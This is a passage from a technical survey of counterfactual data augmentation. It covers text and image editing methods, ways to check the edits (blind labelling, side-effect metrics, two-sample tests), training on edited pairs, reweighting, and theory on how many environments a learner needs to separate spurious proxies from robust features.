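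It starts by picking out the words that name things, such as "movie" and "plot devices", with the help of ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts. Words that express an opinion mostly don't qualify. The researchers also use two versions of the language model GPT-2, one trained further on positive sentences only and the other on negative sentences only. To turn a negative sentence $x$ into a positive one, a search procedure looks for the new sentence $y$ that maximizes

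$$p^{+}(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{j} (1 - C_j).$$

$p^{+}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the positive version of GPT-2 gives to $y$ as a continuation of the opening of $x$. $C_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th required word appears in $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the large constant $\lambda$ sets a heavy penalty for each missing word. The opening is either the first word of $x$ or the longest beginning of $x$ that a sentiment classifier labels neutral, depending on the version of the method.

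The new sentences differ much more from the originals than other edits do. The average edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between two texts, was 13 for word swaps, 20 for human revisions, and 48 or 89 for the new sentences, depending on the version. The new sentences were also more fluent, as measured by how predictable they were to a separate language model. Human revisions were less predictable, and word swaps were the least predictable.

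Howard and colleagues then trained the classifier RoBERTa on single sentences from film reviews. Every training set had 8,173 sentences, of which 2,203 were edited. On Amazon product reviews, the looser edits and human revisions both gave 91.9% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for word swaps and 90.4% for no edits. On tweets, human revisions gave 80.3%, the looser edits 78.7% and no edits 77.9%. Each number is an average over 30 training runs. The differences are small, partly because RoBERTa did well without any edits.

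When the researchers checked 50 of the new sentences without knowing which method had produced them, only about half had changed sentiment, and the word swaps did worse. So this method, like CORE, produces useful training data but unreliable labels. Howard and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use the sentences as a test set.

The best edit seems to lie between a minimal change and an unrelated example. When GPT-2 no longer had to use the required words and wrote a new sentence of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell on every test except the original film reviews. When the researchers produced several candidates for each original, the closest candidates generally helped more on other kinds of text than the most distant ones.

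The method was too slow for full-length reviews, and a new task requires training language models for each label. That is possible for positive and negative sentiment, but not for multiple-choice questions, because the texts that go with answer C share no general style.

### Cutting out, pasting and filling

With images, a mask can do the work of deciding what changes. Let $x$ be a photograph and $r$ a mask that is 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat{x}$ be replacement pixels. Multiplying pixel by pixel (written $\odot$), Chang and colleagues define two edits:

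$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{new background:} \quad & r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot \hat{x} \\
\text{object removed:} \quad & (1 - r) \odot x + r \odot \hat{x}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first edit keeps the label, and the second changes it to "not cow". Pasting a cut-out animal into another scene is the first edit with a second photograph as $\hat{x}$. The replacement can also be plain grey, random noise, the region's own pixels shuffled, a repeated tile from elsewhere in the image, or the output of an *inpainting* model, a network that fills holes with plausible content.

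Their 2021 experiments on the Waterbirds dataset show how much depends on this choice. Other researchers had made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto background scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

| Edited images added to training | Bird on its usual background | Bird on the opposite background |
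|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Bird replaced with its own shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Bird replaced with grey | 96.0% | 81.9% |
| Bird replaced by inpainting | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Inpainting and noise backgrounds together | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Shuffling the bird's pixels did worse than no edit. A shuffled patch keeps the bird's colours, so the model may have learned that those colours mean "not a waterbird". Inpainting did best, and Chang and colleagues conclude that removing an object works best when the filled area looks natural. On their nine-class dataset, they also removed a rectangle around the object instead of cutting along its outline, because a cow-shaped hole would still show that the object was a cow.

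Filling with tiles lowered accuracy on that dataset when backgrounds were misleading, but was one of the better choices for camera-trap photographs. The inpainting model, trained on ordinary photographs, didn't help at new camera locations. Chang and colleagues advise trying several fillings.

Swapping backgrounds did little for their camera-trap classifier. When they replaced each training background with a tile from a photograph of another class, the area under the curve at new locations (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) rose from 70.2 to 70.8, which is within the variation between training runs. Gao and colleagues gained more on their camera-trap data from a similar edit, but they used real empty frames as backgrounds, which look more believable than a repeated tile. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different data and different scores.

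Both edits require a box or an outline for every image. Chang and colleagues suggest that existing segmentation models could supply most of them, with a few hand-drawn examples for unfamiliar classes. The boxes can also be used without editing the images. A model trained with a penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the box scored 72.2 at the new camera locations, slightly better than with any single edit, and combining the penalty with tile-filled images raised the score to 74.0.

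A mask can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. A network that recognizes elephants by their skin texture can still do so with cut-out elephants, because they keep that texture.

### Generating shape, texture and background separately

The Counterfactual Generative Networks that Sauer and Geiger built in 2021 can separate texture from shape. Shape, texture and background each have their own network, and a fixed rule combines the outputs with the same arithmetic as cutting and pasting:

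$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b,$$

where $m$ is a mask from the shape network, $f$ a field of texture and $b$ a background.

All three networks start as copies of BigGAN, an existing generator that draws a picture from a class name and random noise. Training then adapts each copy to a different task. For shape, a ready-made tool finds the most prominent object in the picture and turns the picture into a mask. For texture, the network learns to match patches taken from inside the mask, until the object's surface fills the whole frame. For the background, the network learns to produce pictures in which the tool finds no prominent object, so the object shrinks and disappears during training. The combined image also has to resemble what the original BigGAN draws from the same class and noise.

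During this training, all three networks get the same class. Afterwards each can get a different one, for example the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and the background of a diving scene. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, which gives $1000^3$, or a billion, combinations. A classifier with several outputs then trains on these pictures, and each output has to predict the class given to one of the networks. The output for shape can't rely on texture or background, since those vary at random.

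On ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger used equal numbers of real and generated images. A smaller share of generated images gave worse results, and a larger share took longer without improving them. They report better robustness on unfamiliar kinds of images, with a marginal drop in accuracy on ordinary ones. On coloured and textured handwritten digits, more generated images always improved the results.

This method generates both images in a pair from noise rather than editing a photograph, so it can't show what a particular training photograph would look like with another texture. It also assumes that a picture has one main object and that shape, texture and background are the right way to divide it up. The masks aren't always clean, and some left pieces of tree attached to elephants.

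Sauer and Geiger were able to train the system on a single graphics processor because BigGAN already existed for ImageNet. But *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of such models, calls the approach potentially computationally demanding, inefficient and not generalizable, because it relies on BigGAN for each of its parts. Someone with medical scans, for example, might first have to train a comparable generator.

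### Editing with text-to-image models

Text-to-image models let an editor describe a change in words. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, guided by a caption. They started with 25,014 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

The program first edits the caption. It hides one noun at a time, uses a language model to get the ten most likely replacements, and keeps the nouns that leave the caption similar in meaning, but not too similar. It then picks the replacement that makes the most fluent caption. For example, a dog next to a paper becomes a dog next to a book.

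Drawing the two captions separately would give two different dogs in two different rooms. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt prevents this by reusing, in the second drawing, the pattern that linked words to regions of the picture in the first. How long to share the pattern depends on the change, since replacing a large object requires more freedom than replacing a small one. The program therefore draws 100 pairs for each caption pair with different amounts of sharing. It discards pairs that fit their captions poorly and keeps the pair with the highest value of

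$$\frac{(T_c - T_o) \cdot (I_c - I_o)}{\lVert T_c - T_o \rVert \, \lVert I_c - I_o \rVert}.$$

$T_o$ and $T_c$ are numerical representations of the original and edited captions, and $I_o$ and $I_c$ represent the two pictures. All four come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The value is high when the pictures differ in the same direction as the captions.

By design, the program discarded most of what it generated, keeping 17,410 of 2.45 million pairs, or about one in 140. Human annotators then chose which of the two captions matched each picture. They picked the right one for 79% of the pictures generated from original captions and 67% of those generated from edited captions. Le and colleagues suspect that the sharing sometimes keeps the edited picture too close to the original.

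Changing the paper in the picture to a book preserves the label for a dog breed classifier, but it changes which caption is correct for a model that matches pictures with captions.

Le and colleagues tested the second use by training CLIP further on real and generated pairs and averaging the results of 25 runs. On a test of matching pictures with captions from another collection, training on 13,928 real pairs raised the score from 84.1% to 89.1%. Replacing half of the real pairs with generated ones left the score practically the same. Adding about 20,900 generated pairs to all the real ones raised the score to 89.5%. So generated pairs worked about as well as real ones, but adding many of them helped little.

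On six image-recognition datasets, CLIP averaged 79.5% when trained on half real and half generated pairs, against 78.9% when trained on real pairs only. About three quarters of that difference came from one dataset, CIFAR-100. Le and colleagues also found that removing pictures annotators matched to the wrong caption made almost no difference. This agrees with CORE's results on noisy labels, but with gains this small, any harm from the errors would be hard to detect. CLIP also helped select the pictures it later trained on, which may have filtered out the pairs it could have learned most from.

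As with Sauer and Geiger's method, both pictures in a pair are synthetic. The program changes only nouns, so it leaves colours, actions and lighting alone unless they happen to change with the noun. Newer image generators probably follow captions more closely than Stable Diffusion did at the time, which would reduce mismatches and discarded pictures.

### Costs, reach and typical failures

Automatic editors reduce the cost of writing edits, but people may need to check the results. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 for each check of a sentence pair, or $0.45 for three checks. If 59% of machine-made edits pass, as in CORE's sample of film reviews, checking costs about $0.76 per valid edit, compared with about $1.30 for a usable human revision. The saving would be smaller for long reviews, which take longer to check, and larger with a better language model.

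| Editor | Cost per edit | Features it can reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $0.65 and about 5 minutes in 2019, with two revisions for each usable pair | Anything a reader understands, including sarcasm | Each revision changes only a few of the features that could carry the label |
| Word swaps | Almost nothing once someone has listed 100 to 300 words | Single words with a clear opposite | The verdict stays the same, or the sentence becomes unnatural |
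| Retrieval and a language model | One request to the model, after training a search tool on human-edited pairs | Wording found in other real texts | Wrong label in about 40% of edits (2022) |
| Steered sentence generation | A slow search, impractical beyond single sentences in 2022 | Everything in a sentence except its topic words | No change of sentiment in about half of the sentences |
| Cutting and pasting | An outline or box for each image | Everything outside the object | Artificial or implausible scenes |
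| Filling a region | An outline or box for each image, plus an inpainting model for the best results | The whole background, or the presence of the object | The filling gives away what was there |
| Separate generators | Little per image, but a large pre-trained generator must exist | Shape, texture and background of one main object | Masks that include parts of the surroundings |
| Text-to-image model | About 140 generated pairs for each pair kept in 2023 | Nouns in a caption | The picture doesn't clearly match its caption in about 27% of cases |

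## Checking the edits and training on them

Every kind of editor makes mistakes, and training on a bad edit can be worse than leaving it out. Edits go wrong in four main ways, and each needs its own check.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes when it should stay, or stays when it should change | A word swap leaves a sarcastic review hostile, but it now counts as positive | People label the edited text without knowing the intended label |
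| Another feature moves along with the target | Changing a patient's sex in a scan also makes the disease look more advanced | Classifiers or formulas measure the other features before and after |
| The target moves only part of the way | A rewritten review no longer says "romance" but still describes the wedding | A classifier looks for the old value of the target |
| The editor leaves a trace that helps predict the label | All the landbirds on water are generated pictures | A two-sample test compares edited and unedited examples |

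### Labelling the edits blind

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two prompting methods to have five language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, try to edit texts so that their labels flipped. The texts were news articles (four topics), film-review sentences (positive or negative) and sentence pairs from natural language inference. To check the new labels, ninety native English speakers chose labels for samples of 45 edits, with at least two people reading each edit.

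The readers gave a new label to every edited sentence pair, to between 62% and 87% of the news articles, and to between 42% and 73% of the film sentences, depending on the model and method. With 45 edits in a sample, a result near 50% could be off by about 15 points either way. Anyone who wants a usable error rate for their own edits should therefore label a few hundred.

This measure is also lenient, because it counts any label other than the original as a success. If an editor meant to turn an entailment into a contradiction but produced a neutral pair, the edit passes even though its intended label is wrong. Training on the label the readers chose is safer. Readers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some edits probably have no clear label and are best thrown away.

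Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper, but even the best judges differed from the readers by 22.78 percentage points on average. In one case, readers found that the label had changed in 42% of film sentences, while seven judge models marked a change in 74% to 86%. On sentence pairs, the judges instead missed many label changes that the readers had confirmed.

The judges that agreed most with the readers came from a different model family than the editor and had not been trained on the dataset. Models trained on their labels also did better on out-of-distribution data. Judges that had been trained on the dataset were the most accurate on ordinary examples but often the worst at checking edits. Wang and colleagues suspect data contamination is the reason. Another possible reason is that a classifier trained on the original data relies on proxies in that data, which the edits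 are supposed to break.

### Measuring what else moved

A correct label doesn't show that the rest of the text stayed the same. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures both requested and unrequested changes by treating each text as a point whose coordinates are its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each computed by a fixed formula and scaled from 0 to 1. *Miscalibration* is the error in the requested direction divided by the distance requested. *Orthogonality* is the movement in other directions divided by the total distance the text moved. Both are 0 for a perfect rewrite.

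Suppose an editor wants to raise a text's difficulty from 0.4 to 0.8 and keep its formality at 0.5, but the rewrite has difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.8. The rewrite covered half of the requested distance in difficulty, so its miscalibration is 0.5. Its orthogonality is the change in formality, 0.3, divided by the total distance moved, $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36$, which gives about 0.83.

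Chang and colleagues asked language models for 2,048 rewrites, each with three features to change. Larger models hit the target more accurately, with a median miscalibration of 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.667 for the 8-billion version. But even the best model had a median orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes, of 0.718. Different prompts, including instructions not to change anything else, didn't help. Generating many rewrites and keeping the closest one did, but it takes much more compute and only protects measured features. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and later ones may do better, although the newer models in the study had no meaningful advantage.

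Image generators have a related problem, which Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace to a common setting. A diffusion model can draw an image $x$ to match a list of attributes $c$, such as a patient's sex and disease status. To make the attributes show more clearly, users raise a guidance weight $\omega$, so that the model draws from

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{\omega}.$$

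The weight $\omega$ applies to the whole list, so if an editor changes the sex and raises $\omega$ to make that change visible, the disease becomes more pronounced as well. If disease is the label, the edited scans then show more severe cases than the originals.

Xia and colleagues instead give one weight to the attributes that the edit should affect and another to the rest. They report fewer unintended changes on natural and medical images. The method assumes that the groups of attributes are independent given the partly drawn image, and someone has to specify which attributes belong in which group.

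They also check that undoing an edit gives back the original image. This check detects lost detail, but it can miss a side effect that the reverse edit also undoes, so it doesn't replace measuring the other attributes.

Partial edits are a particular risk in long texts. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) notes that removing every reference to an attribute, such as a person's sexual orientation, often takes several changes. A rule that prefers the smallest edit would favour incomplete edits. The paper's filters therefore reject only edits that make unnecessary changes, and people rate the rest.

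### Traces of the editor

Even if every edit is correct, the edited examples may look different from the originals, which can undo the benefit of adding them. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) shows how this can happen when generated images are added to real ones, but the argument applies to edited copies too.

A hypothetical set of 2,000 bird photographs, 95% of which show the bird on its usual background, can be balanced by adding generated pictures until all four combinations of bird type and background are equally common.

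| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Generated | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Together | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The background alone no longer predicts the type of bird. But a model that can recognize generated pictures could learn that water means "waterbird" in a real picture and "landbird" in a generated one, and the reverse for land. That rule is right for 3,700 of the 3,800 pictures. New photographs are all real, so on them it gives the same predictions as the old background rule.

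The genre-swapped film reviews have the same weakness. A model that can tell copies from originals can apply the genre rule to the originals and reverse it for the copies, which gives the right label for 360 of the 400 reviews. Qraitem and colleagues prove that when a dataset links the label to a proxy such as genre, adding synthetic data cannot make the label independent of the proxy and the real-or-synthetic trace taken together, because the real data still contains the link.

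A trace can be a simple habit, such as reversing a statement by inserting "not". People and models often do this, and training on these edits can make a model rely on negation even more than before.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same source. One simple version is to train a classifier to tell them apart and check whether it beats chance on examples it hasn't seen. The two sets should have the same label and the same value of the target feature, for instance generated landbirds on water and real landbirds on water, because otherwise the classifier may just detect the intended change. If the classifier succeeds, there is a trace that a model could use, though the model won't necessarily use it.

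Qraitem and colleagues avoid the problem by training in two stages, first on balanced generated images and then on real ones. The model never sees both kinds together, so it can't gain anything by telling them apart. The real images still link class to background, so the second stage also uses methods such as showing the model equal numbers from every combination of the two. The researchers report accuracy gains over earlier methods of up to 20% on the combination where the model does worst.

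Another way is to put the originals through the same process as the edits. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) compares an edited image with the same generator's reconstruction of the original, rather than with the original. *RATE* (2024) similarly uses rewrites of rewrites to correct for rewriting errors in tests of reward models. For text, a language model could rewrite every original review without changing its genre, so that all the training texts carried the same trace of rewriting.

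### Editors who guess the context

An edit can pass all these checks and still be only one of several correct versions. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, illustrate this with a product-review example. The label is whether a review is helpful, which depends on its content, and the proxy is whether the reviewer liked the product. 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and half of each group like the product.

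| Reviewer | Opinion | Share of reviews | Tone of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Likes it | 45% | Positive |
| Straightforward | Dislikes it | 45% | Negative |
| Sarcastic | Likes it | 5% | Neutral |
| Sarcastic | Dislikes it | 5% | Positive |

An editor receives a helpful review with a positive tone and has to rewrite it as if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion. There is a 90% chance that the reviewer is straightforward and likes the product, so the editor assumes this and writes a negative version. But a sarcastic reviewer who dislikes the product could have written the same review, and would have written a neutral one if they had liked it. A model trained on the pair learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but the pair gives it no information about how to treat a neutral tone.

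Mouli and colleagues prove that an editor who always picks the most likely opinion never imposes more invariance than an editor who considers all of them, and in general imposes less. In this small example, the gap would close if the training data also had neutral reviews by sarcastic fans and the editor recognized them, because the edited versions of those reviews would have a positive tone. The proof uses a separate linear example, in which the gap remains for every possible input. Mouli and colleagues did not run an experiment, so it is unclear how much the bias matters in practice.

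If each example gets only its most likely edit, the rarer contexts never appear, however many examples there are. The remedy is to cover every likely context, for example by giving human editors a context drawn at random according to its probability.

### A worked case with clinical notes

Context matters even more in medicine. A clinical note reflects both the patient and the writer, so the editor has to imagine what another writer would have written about the same patient. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) address the whole problem in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*.

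Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors, nurses and other staff, who each write notes in their own style. A classifier that predicts a condition from a note can therefore learn to recognize the writer. At another hospital, different people write the notes, so the styles it learned no longer predict the condition.

Let $x_i$ be the note about patient $i$, $y_i$ the patient's condition and $c$ one of $K$ caregivers. Ideally, every caregiver would have written a note about every patient. Writing $\hat{x}_i(c)$ for an estimate of caregiver $c$'s version, $h$ for the classifier and $\ell$ for its error on one example, training would then minimize the augmented loss

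$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\, y_i\big).$$

Each condition appears equally often with each caregiver's style, so style does not help predict the condition. Feder and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier for such data also has the highest worst-case accuracy across all possible links between caregivers and conditions. The proof assumes that the information about the condition can be recovered from the note.

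Estimating the missing notes is the difficult part. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver's notes may add false blood pressure readings for other patients, because it has learned a fact about the patients as part of the caregiver's style. To separate the two, Feder and colleagues use other data from the patient's record, such as vital signs, medications and lab results. They assume that among patients with the same record data, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. Every caregiver must also have a chance of seeing every kind of patient.

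They estimate the missing texts in two ways. The first is *matching*, in which they find examples by another person with similar auxiliary data and the same label, and ask a language model to rewrite the text in the style of those examples.

The second is *difference-in-differences*, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes over time. A patient's stay produces progress notes and, at the end, a discharge summary. Take patient $i$, and find a similar patient $j$ who had the same caregiver for the earlier note and caregiver $c$ for the summary. The estimate is

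$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + (x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}}),$$

where "pre" marks the earlier note. If some measure of writing went from 4 to 9 for patient $j$, and patient $i$'s earlier note scored 3, the estimate for patient $i$'s summary is 8. The assumption is that both patients' notes would have changed by the same amount under the same caregiver. The calculation works on numerical representations of the notes, so it produces no text for a person to read and relabel.

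The notes by caregiver $c$ also allow a two-sample test. Among patients with similar record data, the estimated notes should look like those that caregiver $c$ really wrote. This checks the editor directly, but only for kinds of patient that caregiver $c$ has seen.

The error that remains enters a bound, which Feder and colleagues call Lemma 2. Let $R_\perp(h)$ be the classifier's error rate on ideal data in which caregiver and condition are unrelated. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

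$$R_\perp(h) \le \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d\big(\text{estimated notes for } c,\ \text{true notes for } c\big) + \lambda_{\text{aug}}.$$

The first term is the error on the augmented training data. The second is the uncertainty from having only $N$ patients, which doesn't shrink as $K$ grows because extra versions of a patient's note add no new patients. The third is the editor's average error, where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. More patients don't reduce this term unless they make the editor more accurate.

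The last term, $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$, is the extra error from choosing the best classifier for the edited data instead of the ideal data, and it is zero when the edits are perfect. The proof in the appendix defines it differently, as the error rate of the best classifier for the ideal data on that data plus its error rate on the edited data. When the edits are perfect, this sum is still twice the classifier's error rate on the ideal data.

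Feder and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of more than 2 million notes from one Boston medical center, and tested on notes from other hospitals. In predicting clinical conditions, difference-in-differences raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training, and also beat reweighting and invariance penalties. In finding personal details left in anonymized notes, it raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 66.9 to 71.9, while reweighting reached 70.0. Naive augmentation, where a language model wrote more examples, scored 66.5 at the new hospitals but did best at the original one, so anyone testing only at the original hospital would have chosen the wrong method for the new ones.

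They tried matching on restaurant reviews, where the proxy was whether a review mentioned the food. They selected the training data so that mentioning the food had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall rating. GPT-4 then rewrote reviews as if a more or less detailed reviewer had written them, using matched reviews as examples.

| Training data | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy with the spurious link |
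|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation, in the style of random reviews | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Style of reviews with the same ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Matched reviews that differ in mentioning food | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last method added 2,537 reviews, while the other two kinds of rewriting added 1,000 and 926. Some of its lead may come from having more added reviews, although none of the additions improved accuracy on the original data. The test is also small, with 755 reviews.

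Feder and colleagues tested how much editor error the method can tolerate by simulating data with eight caregivers and deliberately corrupting the edits. A perfect edit would move the proxy features all the way from one caregiver's values to another's. The corrupted edits moved them a random fraction of that distance, averaging as little as 20%. With 600 training examples and a strong spurious correlation, the method outperformed the others even with these edits.

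That is encouraging for editors who stop partway. But these spoiled edits left the robust features unchanged, so we can learn little from the result about edits that accidentally change the label.

### The arithmetic of mixing

The simplest way to use edits is to mix them with the originals and train as usual. How much of the link remains depends on how the editor sets the proxy. Let the label $y$ and the proxy $z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. Their correlation is then the average of $yz$, and a correlation of 0.8 means that they agree in 90% of examples. Adding $m$ copies of each original, with correlation $r$ among the copies, gives a mixture with correlation

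$$\frac{0.8 + m\,r}{1 + m}.$$

To make *randomized* copies, an editor sets the proxy by a coin toss, so $r = 0$. To make *mirrored* copies, the editor always switches the proxy to its other value, so $r = -0.8$. The label stays the same in both cases.

| Copies of each original | Correlation in the mixture | Proxy agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 90% |
| One randomized | 0.4 | 70% |
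| Four randomized | 0.16 | 58% |
| One mirrored | 0 | 50% |
| Two mirrored | −0.27 | 37% |

Adding randomized copies weakens the link between the proxy and the label, but removing it this way requires dropping the originals and training on the randomized copies alone. Adding one mirrored copy of each original removes the link exactly, however strong it was, but adding a second creates a link in the opposite direction. The augmented loss of Feder and colleagues uses every value of the proxy once for each example, which is the same as adding one mirrored copy when the proxy has two values.

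By the same formula, if a fraction $f$ of the mirrored copies fail to change the proxy, the proxy keeps a correlation of $0.8f$ with the label in the mixture, so a failure rate of one in five leaves 0.16. Wrong labels don't strengthen the proxy's correlation, but they weaken that of robust features. Suppose a robust feature always agrees with the label in the originals, and 41% of the copies have a wrong label, the error rate that Dixit and colleagues found in film reviews. The robust feature's correlation with the recorded label is then 0.18 among the copies and 0.59 in the mixture, which gives the model less reason to learn it.

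### Training on pairs

Mixing ignores which copy belongs to which original. One way to use this information is a *pair penalty*, which adds to the usual loss a cost for giving different answers to an original $x_i$ and its label-preserving edit $x_i'$:

$$\sum_i \Big[ \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \ell(f(x_i'), y_i) + \lambda \big(f(x_i) - f(x_i')\big)^2 \Big].$$

With a large $\lambda$, the penalty enforces the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues defined, at least for the pairs in the data. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for a romance and 0.6 for its horror version, both predictions are right, but the penalty still pushes the two probabilities together. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled pairs. Training still needs the ordinary loss, because a model that gave every text the same answer would have zero penalty.

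However, the penalty makes side effects more harmful, because it trains the model to ignore everything the editor changed, including the verdict if an edit accidentally altered it.

For label-flipping pairs the answers should differ, so a penalty on differences would be wrong. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, instead train the model to respond to the change that flipped the label. A network's gradient $g_i$ with respect to its input gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. For a negative review $x_i$ and its positive revision $x_j$, the extra loss is

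$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert}.$$

It is 0 when the gradient points straight from the original to the revision. Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are numerical representations of the texts. Computing it takes two extra backward passes per training batch.

The pair penalty and gradient supervision are closely related. For a small edit, the model's output changes by roughly $g_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$. The pair penalty pushes this product towards zero, and gradient supervision pushes it up.

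Teney and colleagues tested the method on the film reviews and crowd workers' revisions of Kaushik and colleagues, using simple models.

| Training | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6% | 55.3% | 78.6% | 61.0% | 82.8% |
| Originals and revisions, mixed | 82.0% | 88.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 87.4% |
| Mixed, with gradient supervision | 83.8% | 91.2% | 81.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% |
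| Gradient supervision with random pairs | 49.2% | 52.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 57.4% |

Most of the gain on revised reviews came from mixing. Gradient supervision added 0.8 to 2.5 points on each test. Random pairs made the classifier much worse on most of the tests, so the true pairs clearly mattered here.

The evidence from natural language inference is weaker. Mixing lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, a second collection of sentence pairs, from 46.0% to 42.4%, and gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%. But gradient supervision with random pairs reached 45.7%, which suggests much of the recovery came from constraining the gradient, regardless of which pairs were used. All of these scores are low for a task with three possible answers.

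A model had to list the objects left in photographs after an inpainting program had removed others. Its mean average precision was 58.1% without edited training images, 64.0% with them, and 65.2% with both edited images and gradient supervision.

Gradient supervision also trains the model on everything the editor changed, because $x_j - x_i$ includes side effects and traces of the editing along with the words that decide the label. An editor should therefore measure what else the edits changed before using it.

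### Reweighting and invariance penalties

Both of these alternatives avoid editing altogether. *Reweighting* gives each example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)},$$

so that label and proxy are unrelated in the weighted data. Take the 200 invented film reviews again. Each of the 20 reviews that go against the genre rule gets a weight of 5, and each of the other 180 gets about 0.56. A tenth of the reviews then has half of the total weight, and estimates are about as noisy as if there were 72 equally weighted reviews. If no review went against the genre rule, reweighting would be impossible, while an editor could still write the missing combinations.

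Invariance penalties, like the ones that Veitch and colleagues tested on BERT, compare groups of examples instead of pairs, and the right penalty depends on how the data was generated. For the task of finding personal details in clinical notes, adding such a penalty to reweighting lowered F1 at the new hospitals from 70.0 to 69.6.

One clear advantage of reweighting is that its error keeps shrinking as data grows, while the error bound for editing still includes the editor's mistakes. In simulations by Feder and colleagues, edits that moved the proxy only 20% of the way did better than reweighting when data was scarce, but when the spurious link was strong, reweighting overtook them as the training set grew towards 2,000 examples. Edits that moved the proxy 30% of the way still did better than reweighting, at 84.9%, though a classifier that saw only the robust features reached 93.4%. Editing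 is therefore most worthwhile when exceptions to the spurious link are rare and too expensive to collect.

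## How many features a set of edits can cover

Without edits, a learner can tell proxies from robust features only by comparing real environments, such as hospitals, countries or cameras. Several theorems give the number of environments it needs, and in the simplest model this number grows linearly with the number of proxies. Edits change this number because an editor can create an environment that would almost never occur naturally.

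### How many real environments a learner needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the features follow bell curves around averages that depend on the label:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The robust features $z_c$ have the same averages and spread in every environment, while the proxies $z_e$ have averages and spread that vary between environments. The learner observes a mixture of both that loses no information. It knows which environment each example comes from and has unlimited examples from each.

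Let $d_e$ be the number of proxy dimensions and $E$ the number of training environments. If the mixture is linear, the best solution under invariant risk minimization is the classifier that uses every robust feature and no proxy if and only if $E > d_e$. The "if" part excludes coincidences that have probability zero when the environments vary freely. The "only if" part assumes that the environments' proxy averages are linearly independent.

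A small invented example shows the problem with having too few environments. Cows are labeled $+1$ and camels $-1$, and there are two proxies, grass and bright light. Cow photographs average 2 for grass and 1 for light in one country, and 1 for grass and 2 for light in another. Camel photographs average the negatives of these values, and the spread is the same everywhere. Each proxy alone is more predictive in one country than in the other, so a learner can discard it. But the sum of the two averages 3 for cows in both countries, so it looks robust. In a third country, where cows average 1 for both proxies, the sum averages 2, which shows that it isn't robust.

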